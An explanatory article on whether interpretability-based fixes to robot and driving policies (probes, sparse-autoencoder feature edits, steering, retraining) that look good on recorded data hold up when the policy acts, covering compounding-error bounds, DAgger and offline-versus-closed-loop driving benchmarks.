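# Do interpretability fixes validated offline hold up when a learned policy acts?

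## What is an interpretability fix, and what are the two ways of testing it?

An interpretability fix is a change to a trained AI system, or a monitor added to it, based on a finding about the system's internals. The systems considered here act in an environment by steering cars, moving robot arms or, in the case of agents built on language models, operating software. Researchers test a fix either by scoring the altered system on previously recorded situations or by letting it act and scoring what happens. Recorded situations are much easier to work with, but a system's actions change what it observes next, so a fix that scores well on recordings may not do as well when the system acts.

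Suppose a robot arm has learned to wipe tables but sometimes presses hard enough to scratch them. An engineer examines the neural network that controls the arm and finds a feature (an internal signal) that strengthens just before the hard presses. When she suppresses it and runs the network on a thousand recorded moments, the network commands gentler pushes. She doesn't yet know whether the arm will press less hard while wiping a whole table, or whether it will still get the table clean. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which scaling single features changed how high a simulated robot lifted a bowl, but it leaves contact and force for later work.

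The network that controls the arm is a policy, a learned function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Here an action is a motor command, such as moving two millimetres down. Many robot policies output a short sequence of commands at once, called an action chunk. The state is the full physical situation at one moment, including the joint angles, the position of the sponge and the force between sponge and table. A policy seldom observes all of it. If the arm has only cameras, the policy has to infer the force from the images. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, with the policy choosing every action. A policy's state distribution is how often it encounters each state when it acts.

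Our arm learned by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions by supervised learning. A person guides the arm through a few hundred wipes while a computer records images and commands, and training then adjusts the network until its commands match the person's. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same method for cars, where the network learns to reproduce a human driver's steering, acceleration and braking. The training objective rewards only agreement with the recorded commands, so scratches and clean tables affect training only through what the person did.

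Much of the recent robotics evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take images and an instruction and output motor actions. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further to imitate expert robot trajectories (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Two VLAs come up often. OpenVLA outputs each action as a string of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. π0.5 has a second network, the action expert, which produces continuous motion from what the vision-language part has computed.

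### Reading the internals

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that estimates a quantity from those numbers. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b, where x holds one layer's activations (averaged over its tokens), ξ̂ is the estimate, and W and b are fitted to examples with known answers. For the wiping arm, a researcher would record activations alongside force-sensor readings, fit the probe on most of the data and check it on the rest.

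A probe needs somebody to choose the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here each uᵢ is a fixed direction, αᵢ is the strength of feature i at this moment, and almost all the strengths are zero. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction. It also penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions instead keep only the largest few strengths. This decomposition is useful because a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives this account for robot policies.

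This training produces features without names. Usually a person names a feature by looking at the moments when it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues are stricter. They fix a list of concepts beforehand, match features to it automatically, and keep a name only if the concept is true for at least 90% of the feature's firings on rollouts that were not used to choose the name.

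Activation replacement swaps a layer's activations for others and runs the rest of the network on them. Swapping in the SAE's reconstruction shows whether the SAE has kept the information the policy uses. Swapping in activations from a different situation, such as the arm hovering instead of pressing, shows whether that layer carries the difference between the two situations.

### The four kinds of fix

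Monitors read a policy's activations and raise an alarm without changing its actions. Ahmed and colleagues built one that tracks named SAE features during a rollout. If the feature for closing the gripper comes on while the feature for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor flags the decision to close as too early. A force monitor on the wiping arm could warn of a scratch in the same way, but a person or a program would still have to stop the arm. Ahmed and colleagues state that they offer no recovery method.

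Other fixes edit the activations while the policy runs. Ablation sets a feature, neuron or layer output to zero or to a neutral value; steering adds, scales or clamps a direction. Jin and colleagues cover ablation and scaling with one formula. If h is the activation vector, zᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, the edited vector is

h′ = h + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ

Setting α = 0 removes the feature's contribution, α = 0.5 halves it, and α = 2 doubles it. The engineer's edit to the wiping arm sets α = 0. This edit has no effect when the feature is already off, and it keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to capture.

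Edits also differ in whether they respond to the situation. Häon and colleagues use fixed-strength steering, overwriting a chosen group of neurons with the same number at every step of a rollout, whatever the robot sees. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe's reading to recompute the size of the edit at each step. If the wiping arm had a limit of 10 newtons and the probe read 14, their method would make the smallest shift in activations that brings the reading down to 10, but it would make no shift if the probe read 8.

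A fix can also change which inputs influence the action. The usual target is a shortcut, an input that predicts the expert's action in the data without being the reason for it. If the person who taught the arm always had a blue bucket nearby on days of heavy scrubbing, the bucket predicts hard presses, and a policy may learn to press hard when it sees one. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes masking the image regions that do not matter to the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a method that drops the wrist camera's images whenever the gripper is closed, and cautions that permanently discarding an input removes information that other tasks may need. Removing an input in these ways is an interpretability fix only if a finding about the policy's internals identified that input. Passing a test for shortcuts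 does not prove that such a fix worked, because, as *PerturBot* (2026) points out, a policy can pass by ignoring an input altogether, including the evidence it needs.

Finally, a diagnosis can guide retraining. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides the clearest case, using a feature of π0.5 that activates when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers ran the model over its training data, marked the stretches where the feature stayed above a threshold, and retrained from the base model with those stretches, about 1.4% of the tokens, excluded from the loss. The new policy runs with no edit to its activations. Because recovery is a useful behaviour, removing it demonstrates a method of control, not a gain in safety. The engineer with the wiping arm could do the same with the demonstrations that activate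 the pressing feature.

### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

Offline evaluation, also known as open-loop evaluation, scores a policy on recorded situations, where its outputs do not affect what comes next. Closed-loop evaluation scores it on rollouts, in a simulator or on real hardware, where its own actions produce the situations it must handle. (Some papers use the same two words for steering, to say whether its strength adapts during a run. That is a separate matter, and an adaptive edit can have a purely offline test.)

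Tampuu and colleagues explain that the distinction matters for a cloned policy because the recordings contain situations caused by the expert's driving, while on the road the model must respond to situations caused by its own. Small mistakes can then lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes, which is known as compounding error. An edit to the model's internals also affects its later internal states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the representation influences the action, the action alters the physical state, and the new state alters the next representation. Once the wiping arm has pushed more gently for a second, the sponge sits differently and the camera image changes, so the pressing feature may take values that appear nowhere in the recordings.

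A test can involve steering and still be offline. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* first edited features to redirect a robot from one object to another and scored only the first action chunk the policy predicted. This offline score gives little evidence about whether the robot would grasp the object. The paper then applied a fixed edit throughout 60 whole trials, with the objects in new places each time, and counted how often the robot chose, grasped and delivered the other object.

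The measures below are the usual ones.

| Measure | Evaluation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Offline | Can a simple function recover this quantity from the activations? |
| Reconstruction error | Offline | How much of the activation vector does the SAE lose? |
| Action error on recorded states | Offline | How far is the policy's action from the expert's in the same situation? |
| Change in the next action after an edit | Offline | Does this part of the network influence the action, and in which direction? |
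| Success rate | Closed-loop | In what share of rollouts does the policy complete the task? |
| Collisions | Closed-loop | How often does the robot or car hit something? |
| Progress | Closed-loop | How far along the route or task does the policy get? |
| Force | Closed-loop | How hard does the robot press or grip over the whole run? |

None of the offline metrics measures harm. In driving, action error is commonly the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that this distance often fails to capture progress, collisions, traffic rules, comfort and recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Reconstruction error has a similar gap because it weights every part of the activation vector equally, whether or not the action depends on that part. Jin and colleagues found that good reconstruction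 did not guarantee a high success rate, so they also measure success rate with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the real activations.

The choice of closed-loop measure also matters. Success rate would miss the wiping arm's fault, because the arm can clean a table and still scratch it. A real example comes from *GIFT* (2026), a study of a robot hand, in which a policy without force readings held every object but squeezed more than twice as hard as a policy that had them. To catch such faults, *FAVLA* (2026) reports peak contact force as well as success rate. Averages can also mislead. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that mean speed is a poor measure of steering, because a robot barely moves while it grasps. Similarly, mean force could hide the single press that does the damage.

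### Three claims that papers run together

"We found the feature behind hard presses and fixed it" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature is present, meaning that the activations contain information about contact force. A probe or a well-tested feature name supports only this claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks, and they urge caution about what to conclude from its presence. A policy may represent the force on the sponge without using it. Ahmed and colleagues likewise say that their own feature names establish only that a feature is on when its concept is true.

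A stronger claim is that the edit changes the next action. Testing this requires comparing the policy's output with and without the edit in the same situation. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat reading and controlling a quantity as separate properties, and hold that success at predicting it does not establish an ability to steer it. Their own method guarantees only that the probe's reading lands inside the target range, so they run separate rollouts to see what the robot does.

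The claim that matters for safety is that the edit makes whole rollouts safer. A requirement such as "never above 10 newtons while wiping the table" applies to a whole trajectory rather than a single push, so only rollouts can test it. The natural design is paired rollouts, which run the original and edited policies from the same starting condition and compare each pair on force and on whether the table is clean. Both measures are necessary because an arm that hovers above the table keeps the force low without cleaning anything. *RealControlBench* (2026) makes the general point for language models that a high score on the target behaviour is not by itself evidence of successful steering, because performance on the original task may have suffered.

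The gentler push could fail over a full rollout. If the sponge leaves a stain, the policy might respond by wiping again, making forty light passes over the table instead of five firm ones. Or it might respond to a sponge that hasn't flattened by commanding a further push. *ReflexArc* (2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of correction, a reflex that pulls a humanoid robot back from contact. In one variant, the main policy worked against the reflex and the impact grew.

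The strongest claim also doesn't imply the weaker ones. Zeroing the pressing feature might make the arm safer only by slowing it down. The safety gain would then be real, but the explanation would be wrong and a poor guide to what the arm will do at the next table. To credit the feature, the engineer has to zero other features of similar strength and show that the arm keeps pressing as before.

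## Why can a policy that looks right on recorded data fail once it acts?

When a cloned policy reaches states that are not in its expert's recordings, how much its performance suffers depends mainly on how long the task runs and whether the policy can recover from mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning (learning tasks from demonstrations) have derived bounds on this loss in performance. Most of their arguments also apply to policies edited after training.

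### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Suppose the robot arm takes T steps to wipe the table. J(π) is the expected number of steps in a rollout of policy π when the sponge is off the strip it should be cleaning, and π* is the expert's policy. In states the expert visits, the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the T steps. An engineer can estimate ε offline from recordings held back from training.

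If the steps had nothing to do with each other, like 200 unrelated photographs to classify, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a much worse bound for a policy that acts:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Running the expert and the policy side by side from the same starting state, with the same chance events, shows where the square comes from. While the two make the same choices, they visit the same states and incur the same costs. The policy therefore makes its first mistake in a state that the expert also visits, where ε applies. If ε is the same at every step, the chance that the policy has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. From then on, the policy may be in a state that no recording contains, so the offline figure no longer applies, and in the worst case the policy incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining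 step. The extra cost is then at most ε + 2ε + … + Tε, or εT(T + 1)/2. If the mistakes instead cluster at the start of the task, the extra cost can reach T²ε.

With T = 200 and an error rate of 0.5%, T²ε is 200, the length of the whole rollout. The loss cannot exceed that length, so Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

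Some problems are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output, so one error can make every item wrong until the next error. For 200 items and a 0.5% error rate, the paper's formula gives about 57 wrong items, compared with about one if the program were given the correct previous item each time.

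The derivation does not depend on how the policy got its error rate, so it also applies to a network that an engineer has edited by hand, with ε measured after the edit.

### DAgger and the price of one mistake

The square comes from assuming that a policy never gets back on course. A cloned policy may well not, since an expert who seldom makes mistakes seldom demonstrates how to correct one. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that collects the missing demonstrations:

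1. The current policy acts, and a computer records the states it visits. (In the first round the expert acts instead.)
2. The expert labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
3. The engineer adds the labelled states to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. She retrains the policy on the whole collection and starts the next round.

After the last round, she keeps the policy that did best in validation. In a variant of the algorithm, the expert acts in place of the policy on some steps in the early rounds, and on a smaller share of them as the rounds go on. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

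The guarantee involves two quantities. One is the error rate ε, now measured on the states that the policy itself visits. The other is u, the price of one mistake: the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything after it. Together they give

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof builds a chain of mixed rollouts, in which the policy takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Raising t by one lets the policy choose one more action, in a state it reached by itself. The cost stays the same if that action matches the expert's and otherwise rises by at most u. Going from an all-expert rollout to an all-policy rollout takes T such changes, and each adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step.

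Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states if it runs for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. They also assume that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) or that the learner does nearly as well over the rounds as the best fixed policy would have done. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for a modern robot policy but comes without a strict guarantee.

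Recoverability, meaning a small u, depends on the task and on what counts as failure. If the sponge slips off its strip and the expert needs five steps to bring it back, u is 5. If the sponge scratches the table, and a scratched table counts as a failure on every remaining step, u can be as large as T, and uTε is then no better than T²ε. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, object to DAgger because the recoverability assumption often fails in risk-sensitive environments. Safety fixes are usually meant for such environments.

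Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which karts can fall off a track floating in space. A human expert supplied the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. The kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of an earlier iterative method, but it did not fall off at all after 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long.

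The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so its recordings never included Mario standing against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position. A test on the planner's recordings could not have found this fault because they contained no such state. The iterative methods reached that position during their own play and learned to get out of it.

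### When querying the expert helps, and when cloning is enough

In the worst case, DAgger has no advantage over ordinary cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite set of |S| states and T steps per rollout, where the learner gets expert advice from N rollouts. They proved that for any learning method there is some task on which its expected shortfall is at least of order |S|T²/N, even if it can query the expert in every state it visits. Ordinary cloning achieves the same rate when the expert is deterministic. The bound arises because N rollouts leave some states unvisited. If the learner later reaches one, it has no information about what the expert would do there or where its own actions lead, and the proof uses tasks in which a wrong guess is ruinous.

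The two results are compatible because u is about as large as T in those tasks. In a follow-up, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner that knows how the environment responds to actions can reduce the growth from T² to T^1.5, because it can plan its way back. They compare this to a driver who has left the road and must know how the car handles to return to it.

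*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more optimistic result for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gives the expert's action probability p. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class can represent it exactly, the shortfall with n demonstrations is at most of order R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear explicitly in this bound, but if every step carries its own cost, as with the wiping arm, R equals T and the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically. Linear growth requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do. If each step had a separate rule to learn, log|Π| would also grow with T and the quadratic rate would return.

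The proof measures error per rollout instead of per step, using the probability ρ that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a rollout. ρ is the same whichever of them is acting, because they take the same actions until they first disagree. A policy that agrees with the expert throughout 99% of the expert's rollouts will therefore agree throughout 99% of its own. The per-step error rate ε does not determine ρ. An ε of 0.5% over 200 steps could mean one mistake in every rollout, or one rollout in 200 that is wrong at every step. In the worst case the extra cost is T times ρ, where T is the number of steps, so it is 200 times larger in the first case than in the second.

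Foster and colleagues also tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the shortfall, with total reward normalised, did not grow as the tasks got longer. They conclude that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot in general improve on log-loss cloning under these assumptions. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that this comparison counts whole labelled trajectories. They count labelled states instead, and prove that a DAgger variant requesting one label per rollout beats cloning when recovering from a mistake loses little reward and a label obtained on request doesn't cost too much more than a recorded one. On four simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps, the variant often needed far fewer labels than cloning, and on several it did as well or better with half as many.

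The assumption that the policy can represent the expert exactly is the weak point in practice. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without it, error can again grow with the horizon T. Even if some policy in the class comes close to the expert over whole trajectories, log-loss training can return one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order T. They prove that every objective built as a sum of per-step losses has this problem. One reason they give for the assumption failing is partial observability. The person who taught the wiping arm could feel the sponge push back, and a policy that sees only camera images cannot copy decisions based on touch, however much data it gets.

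The guarantee of Foster and colleagues covers the policy that training selected, so it no longer applies once an engineer edits that policy by suppressing a feature. The argument about ρ still applies because it holds for any two policies.

### Continuous actions

So far, this section has treated each action as either right or wrong. That works for a game controller, or for a policy like OpenVLA that picks each action from a list of tokens. A policy that outputs continuous motion almost never matches the expert exactly, so its error rate by this measure is close to 100% and only the size of its errors matters.

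*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, when actions are continuous, the error in execution can exceed the error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. For scale, an error that grows by 5% a step is about 17,000 times its original size after 200 steps. The result holds even in stable systems, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away. It covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, as long as the resulting policy responds smoothly to the current state and any noise in its actions does not depend on that state.

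Small errors can grow out of control even in a system that damps disturbances. The proof uses two possible versions of the physics, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which version is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a learner that imitates closely enough to match the recordings destabilises one of them.

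*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) simulated a system in which a policy cloned with the ordinary squared loss drifted further and further from the expert. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end both did better than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, a diffusion policy (which produces an action by gradually removing noise) did better than plain cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Expert data that covers a wide enough spread of states can also keep errors from growing exponentially. If the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid exponential growth without further interaction. The paper uses these results to argue for changing how policies output actions and how people collect demonstrations,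 because changing the learning algorithm would not be enough.

A small change on each recorded state is therefore little evidence that a steering edit to a continuous policy will have a small effect once the policy acts. Suppose an edit lowers every command to the wiping arm by half a millimetre. The arm and its policy may keep the shift small, so that the sponge settles slightly lower, or the policy may respond to each new image by lowering the sponge further. Scoring recorded states one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because the recorded image at step 50 doesn't depend on the edited policy's command at step 49.

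### What changes when someone edits the policy

The bounds above compare a learner with an expert. To judge a fix, an engineer needs to compare the edited policy π′ with the original π, and for that there is an exact formula. Let Aₜ(s, π′) be the extra cost of letting the edited policy choose one action in state s at step t and returning control to the original policy afterwards. This is called an advantage, although with costs a positive value is bad. The performance difference identity is

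J(π′) − J(π) = Σₜ E[Aₜ(s, π′)], with s drawn from the states that **π′** visits at step t

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) credits the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002). The chain of mixed rollouts in the DAgger proof also proves it if the edited policy replaces the learner and the original policy replaces the expert. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves it by expanding the difference in value one step at a time.

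An offline test averages over states that the expert or the original policy visited, but the identity requires an average over states that the edited policy visits. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the average over the old states as an approximation and notes that it is accurate for very small changes to the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the approximation is exact at the old policy but wrong elsewhere because the visited states shift, so improving it does not guarantee better actual performance. Many offline tests of fixes fall short of even this approximation, because they score the edited action by its distance from a recorded one, whereas an advantage includes everything that follows from the action.

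*Trust Region Policy Optimization* points out that if a new policy's choice is at least as good as the old one's in every state, the new policy is at least as good overall, whichever states it visits. Nobody can check an edited neural network in every state. An average gain over recorded states is a much weaker finding, because the edited policy may spend more of its time in the states where the edit does harm.

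How often the edit changes the action limits how far the visited states can shift. Suppose the edit changes the action with probability d per step, measured on rollouts of the original policy. If both policies run side by side as before, they stay together until the edit first changes an action, which happens within T steps with probability at most dT. The probability of any set of states therefore differs between the two policies by at most dT. Ross and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for a policy that sometimes hands control to the expert, and note that their bound is no better than a trivial one when the hand-over probability exceeds 1/T.

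For a rollout of 200 steps, an edit that changes 0.1% of actions gives dT = 0.2. At least 80% of rollouts will then go exactly as before, so offline results describe most of the states the edited policy will encounter. An edit that changes 5% of actions gives dT = 10, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. If the changes occur independently, only about one rollout in 28,000 will have none. The new states might still resemble the old ones, for instance if the arm soon returns to its usual path, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this.

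A small dT limits the benefit of a fix as well as the harm. If the arm scratches the table in 30% of rollouts and dT is 0.2, the edited arm will still scratch it in at least 10%. The limit on harm is also loose when failures are rare. With the same dT, an arm that scratches the table in 2% of rollouts could scratch it in up to 22% after the edit. This bound alone rules out a doubling of the 2% rate only if dT is below 0.02, which over 200 steps means changing fewer than one action in 10,000.

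The value of d depends on the type of edit. When an edit scales a sparse autoencoder feature, d cannot exceed the share of steps on which the feature is active. Edits that respond to a probe's reading, like the force limit for the wiping arm, also leave many steps unchanged. Fixed-strength steering of a continuous policy, even when weak, will usually change every command slightly, so d equals 1 and the bound is uninformative.

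Achiam and colleagues give a bound for safety costs. The rise in cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage over the old policy's states, plus a penalty of 2γDm/(1 − γ)². D measures how much the action probabilities differ on the old states, m is the largest expected advantage in any state, and γ is a discount factor, with 1/(1 − γ) corresponding to the horizon T. The penalty therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon here too. For a horizon of 200 steps, it is about 80,000 times D times m, or 80 times m even when D is only 0.1%. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is large for long horizons and would allow only small updates, so their practical algorithm caps the size of each change instead. Importance weighting, which reweights old recordings to resemble the new states, avoids the penalty but has its own difficulties.

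### A fix that halves the error rate and makes things worse

Suppose the wiping arm's rollouts last 200 steps and the original policy makes a mistake on 0.5% of the steps when it is on course. After each mistake, the sponge is off its strip for 5 steps before the policy brings it back. Each rollout then has about 200 × 0.005 × 5 = 5 off-course steps on average.

An engineer now suppresses a feature she has linked to the mistakes. The error rate on the expert's recordings falls by half, to 0.25%. But the policy also used the feature to bring the sponge back, and without it the arm never recovers. Such a dependence is plausible because π0.5 has a feature that becomes active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. Removing a misleading input could do the same damage if the policy used it to correct itself.

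The edited policy is still on course after t steps with probability 0.9975ᵗ. Summing this probability over t from 1 to 200 gives about 157 expected steps on course, which leaves about 43 expected steps off course.

| | Original policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's recordings | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Time to recover from a mistake | 5 steps | Never recovers |
| Expected off-course steps out of 200 | About 5 | About 43 |
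| Rollouts without any mistake | 37% | 61% |

The last row can mislead anyone who watches only a few rollouts, because the edited policy is flawless more often than the original and its typical rollout looks better. But in the 39% of rollouts where it makes an error, the sponge spends about 109 steps off course on average. For the halved error rate to reduce the average time off course across all rollouts, the edited policy would have to recover within about 10 steps. If it never recovers, its error rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, a twentieth of the original rate, to match the original policy's average.

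The expert's recordings contain no off-course states, so no analysis of them could have exposed the lost recovery. Measuring d on them also gives the wrong value. If the edit prevents half of the mistakes and changes nothing else on course, it alters 0.25% of the actions in the expert's states, which suggests a dT of 0.5. But the original policy's rollouts also include about 5 steps per run when it is bringing the sponge back, and the edit alters those actions too. On these rollouts, d is about 2.7% and dT is above 5, so the engineer would know that her offline result guaranteed nothing. She could then refit the edit on states that the edited policy visits, following the logic of DAgger.

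## How well do scores on recorded driving predict actual driving?

Driving researchers have scored many of the same planners both on recordings and in simulators, and have measured cases like the invented wiping arm, which made fewer mistakes on recordings but did worse in use. A planner is a driving policy that outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The traditional offline score, displacement error, is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and it is a poor guide to how a planner drives. Newer offline scores, which check the planned path for collisions and progress, rank planners much better but can still put two planners in the wrong order on safety.

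### Early comparisons

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks learned from an automated expert's data and chose only the steering angle, while the expert supplied throttle and brake. They then compared each network's steering error on recorded driving with its performance on 25 trips through traffic. The two were only weakly correlated, and a network could drive catastrophically despite very low steering error or drive well despite fairly high error.

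One reason is that an average ignores how errors are arranged in time. If a network alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right, the car wobbles along its lane. If it always steers one degree too far left, the car leaves the road, although the average error is the same. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried a metric that multiplies each error by the car's speed and sums the results over several steps, so that alternating errors cancel. The best of their alternative metrics correlated with actual driving more than 60% better than squared error did. Including recordings from cameras angled 30 degrees to the side also improved the correlation, perhaps because those images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course.

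Researchers still judged many later planners by displacement error, often on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or laser-scanner data. Its average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used those sensors. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar result and traces it to an imbalance in the dataset, which lets a planner score well by relying on the car's own motion. Displacement error on nuScenes is therefore a weak test of safety, since a network can beat planners that use sensors even though it has no way to detect a pedestrian and brake.

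Neither of those results involved a car that drove. The nuPlan benchmark allows a large-scale comparison by scoring the same planner offline and in closed loop, where it drives in 15-second simulations that start from real traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with higher offline scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old, keeps the car on the centre line of its route and sets the acceleration from the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. It scored 38 out of 100 offline and 77 in closed loop. A small network given only the route's centre line and the car's own motion scored 86 offline, the highest of any planner tested, but 54 in closed loop. In one scene, its small errors accumulated until it drove off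 the road.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, reports the same pattern but warns that the simulated traffic follows a similar formula, which may favour a planner built on such a formula. The results of Dauner and colleagues suggest that this advantage explains little of the gap, because the formula scored 76 and the network 50 in a second version of the simulation, where the other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

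Two of their comparisons changed only one part of a planner, which makes them more like a test of a fix:

- A network that saw only the car's current motion scored 69 offline and 51 in closed loop. When it also received the previous two seconds of motion, its offline score rose to 72 and its closed-loop score fell to 38.
- The team's best rule-based planner scored 42 offline and 92 in closed loop. The researchers added a learned correction that altered only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The offline score doubled to 84, and the closed-loop score stayed at 92, because the simulated car's controller ignores that part of the plan.

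The second result shows that a large offline gain can come entirely from outputs that never reach the wheels.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Since then, as Guan and colleagues describe, researchers have moved towards closed-loop benchmarks and towards offline scores that apply driving rules. How well the new offline scores work was still unsettled in 2025, when *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* noted that researchers had rarely studied the link between offline and closed-loop results outside simple settings.

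Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined this link for two widely used benchmarks. The offline one, NAVSIM, gives a planner a recorded scene, asks for a single four-second plan, and checks that plan against the recorded movements of the other road users. Its score for a scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the plan causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area. Violating either condition can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms are comfort (C), progress along the route (EP), and time to collision (TTC), which rewards keeping a safe margin from other vehicles. If a plan has no violations, full marks for TTC and comfort, and 0.8 for progress, its score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92, but it would be 0 if the plan ran into another car.

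In the closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react to it. The Driving Score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle scores 60, because the factor for that collision is 0.6.

Wang and colleagues computed rank correlations from published results for planners that had been through both kinds of test, without running any planners themselves. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

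The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the Driving Score across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a lower error should go with a higher score, but one of this size often arises by chance with only seven planners (p = 0.43). The seven pairs of figures in the paper's table give a weaker correlation, about −0.14. UniAD, the planner with the lowest displacement error, had the second-lowest Driving Score.

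NAVSIM's score predicted the Driving Score far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners (p = 0.002). It put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the right order. Taken alone, its components had correlations of 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions.

| Planner | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score | Driving Score |
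|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
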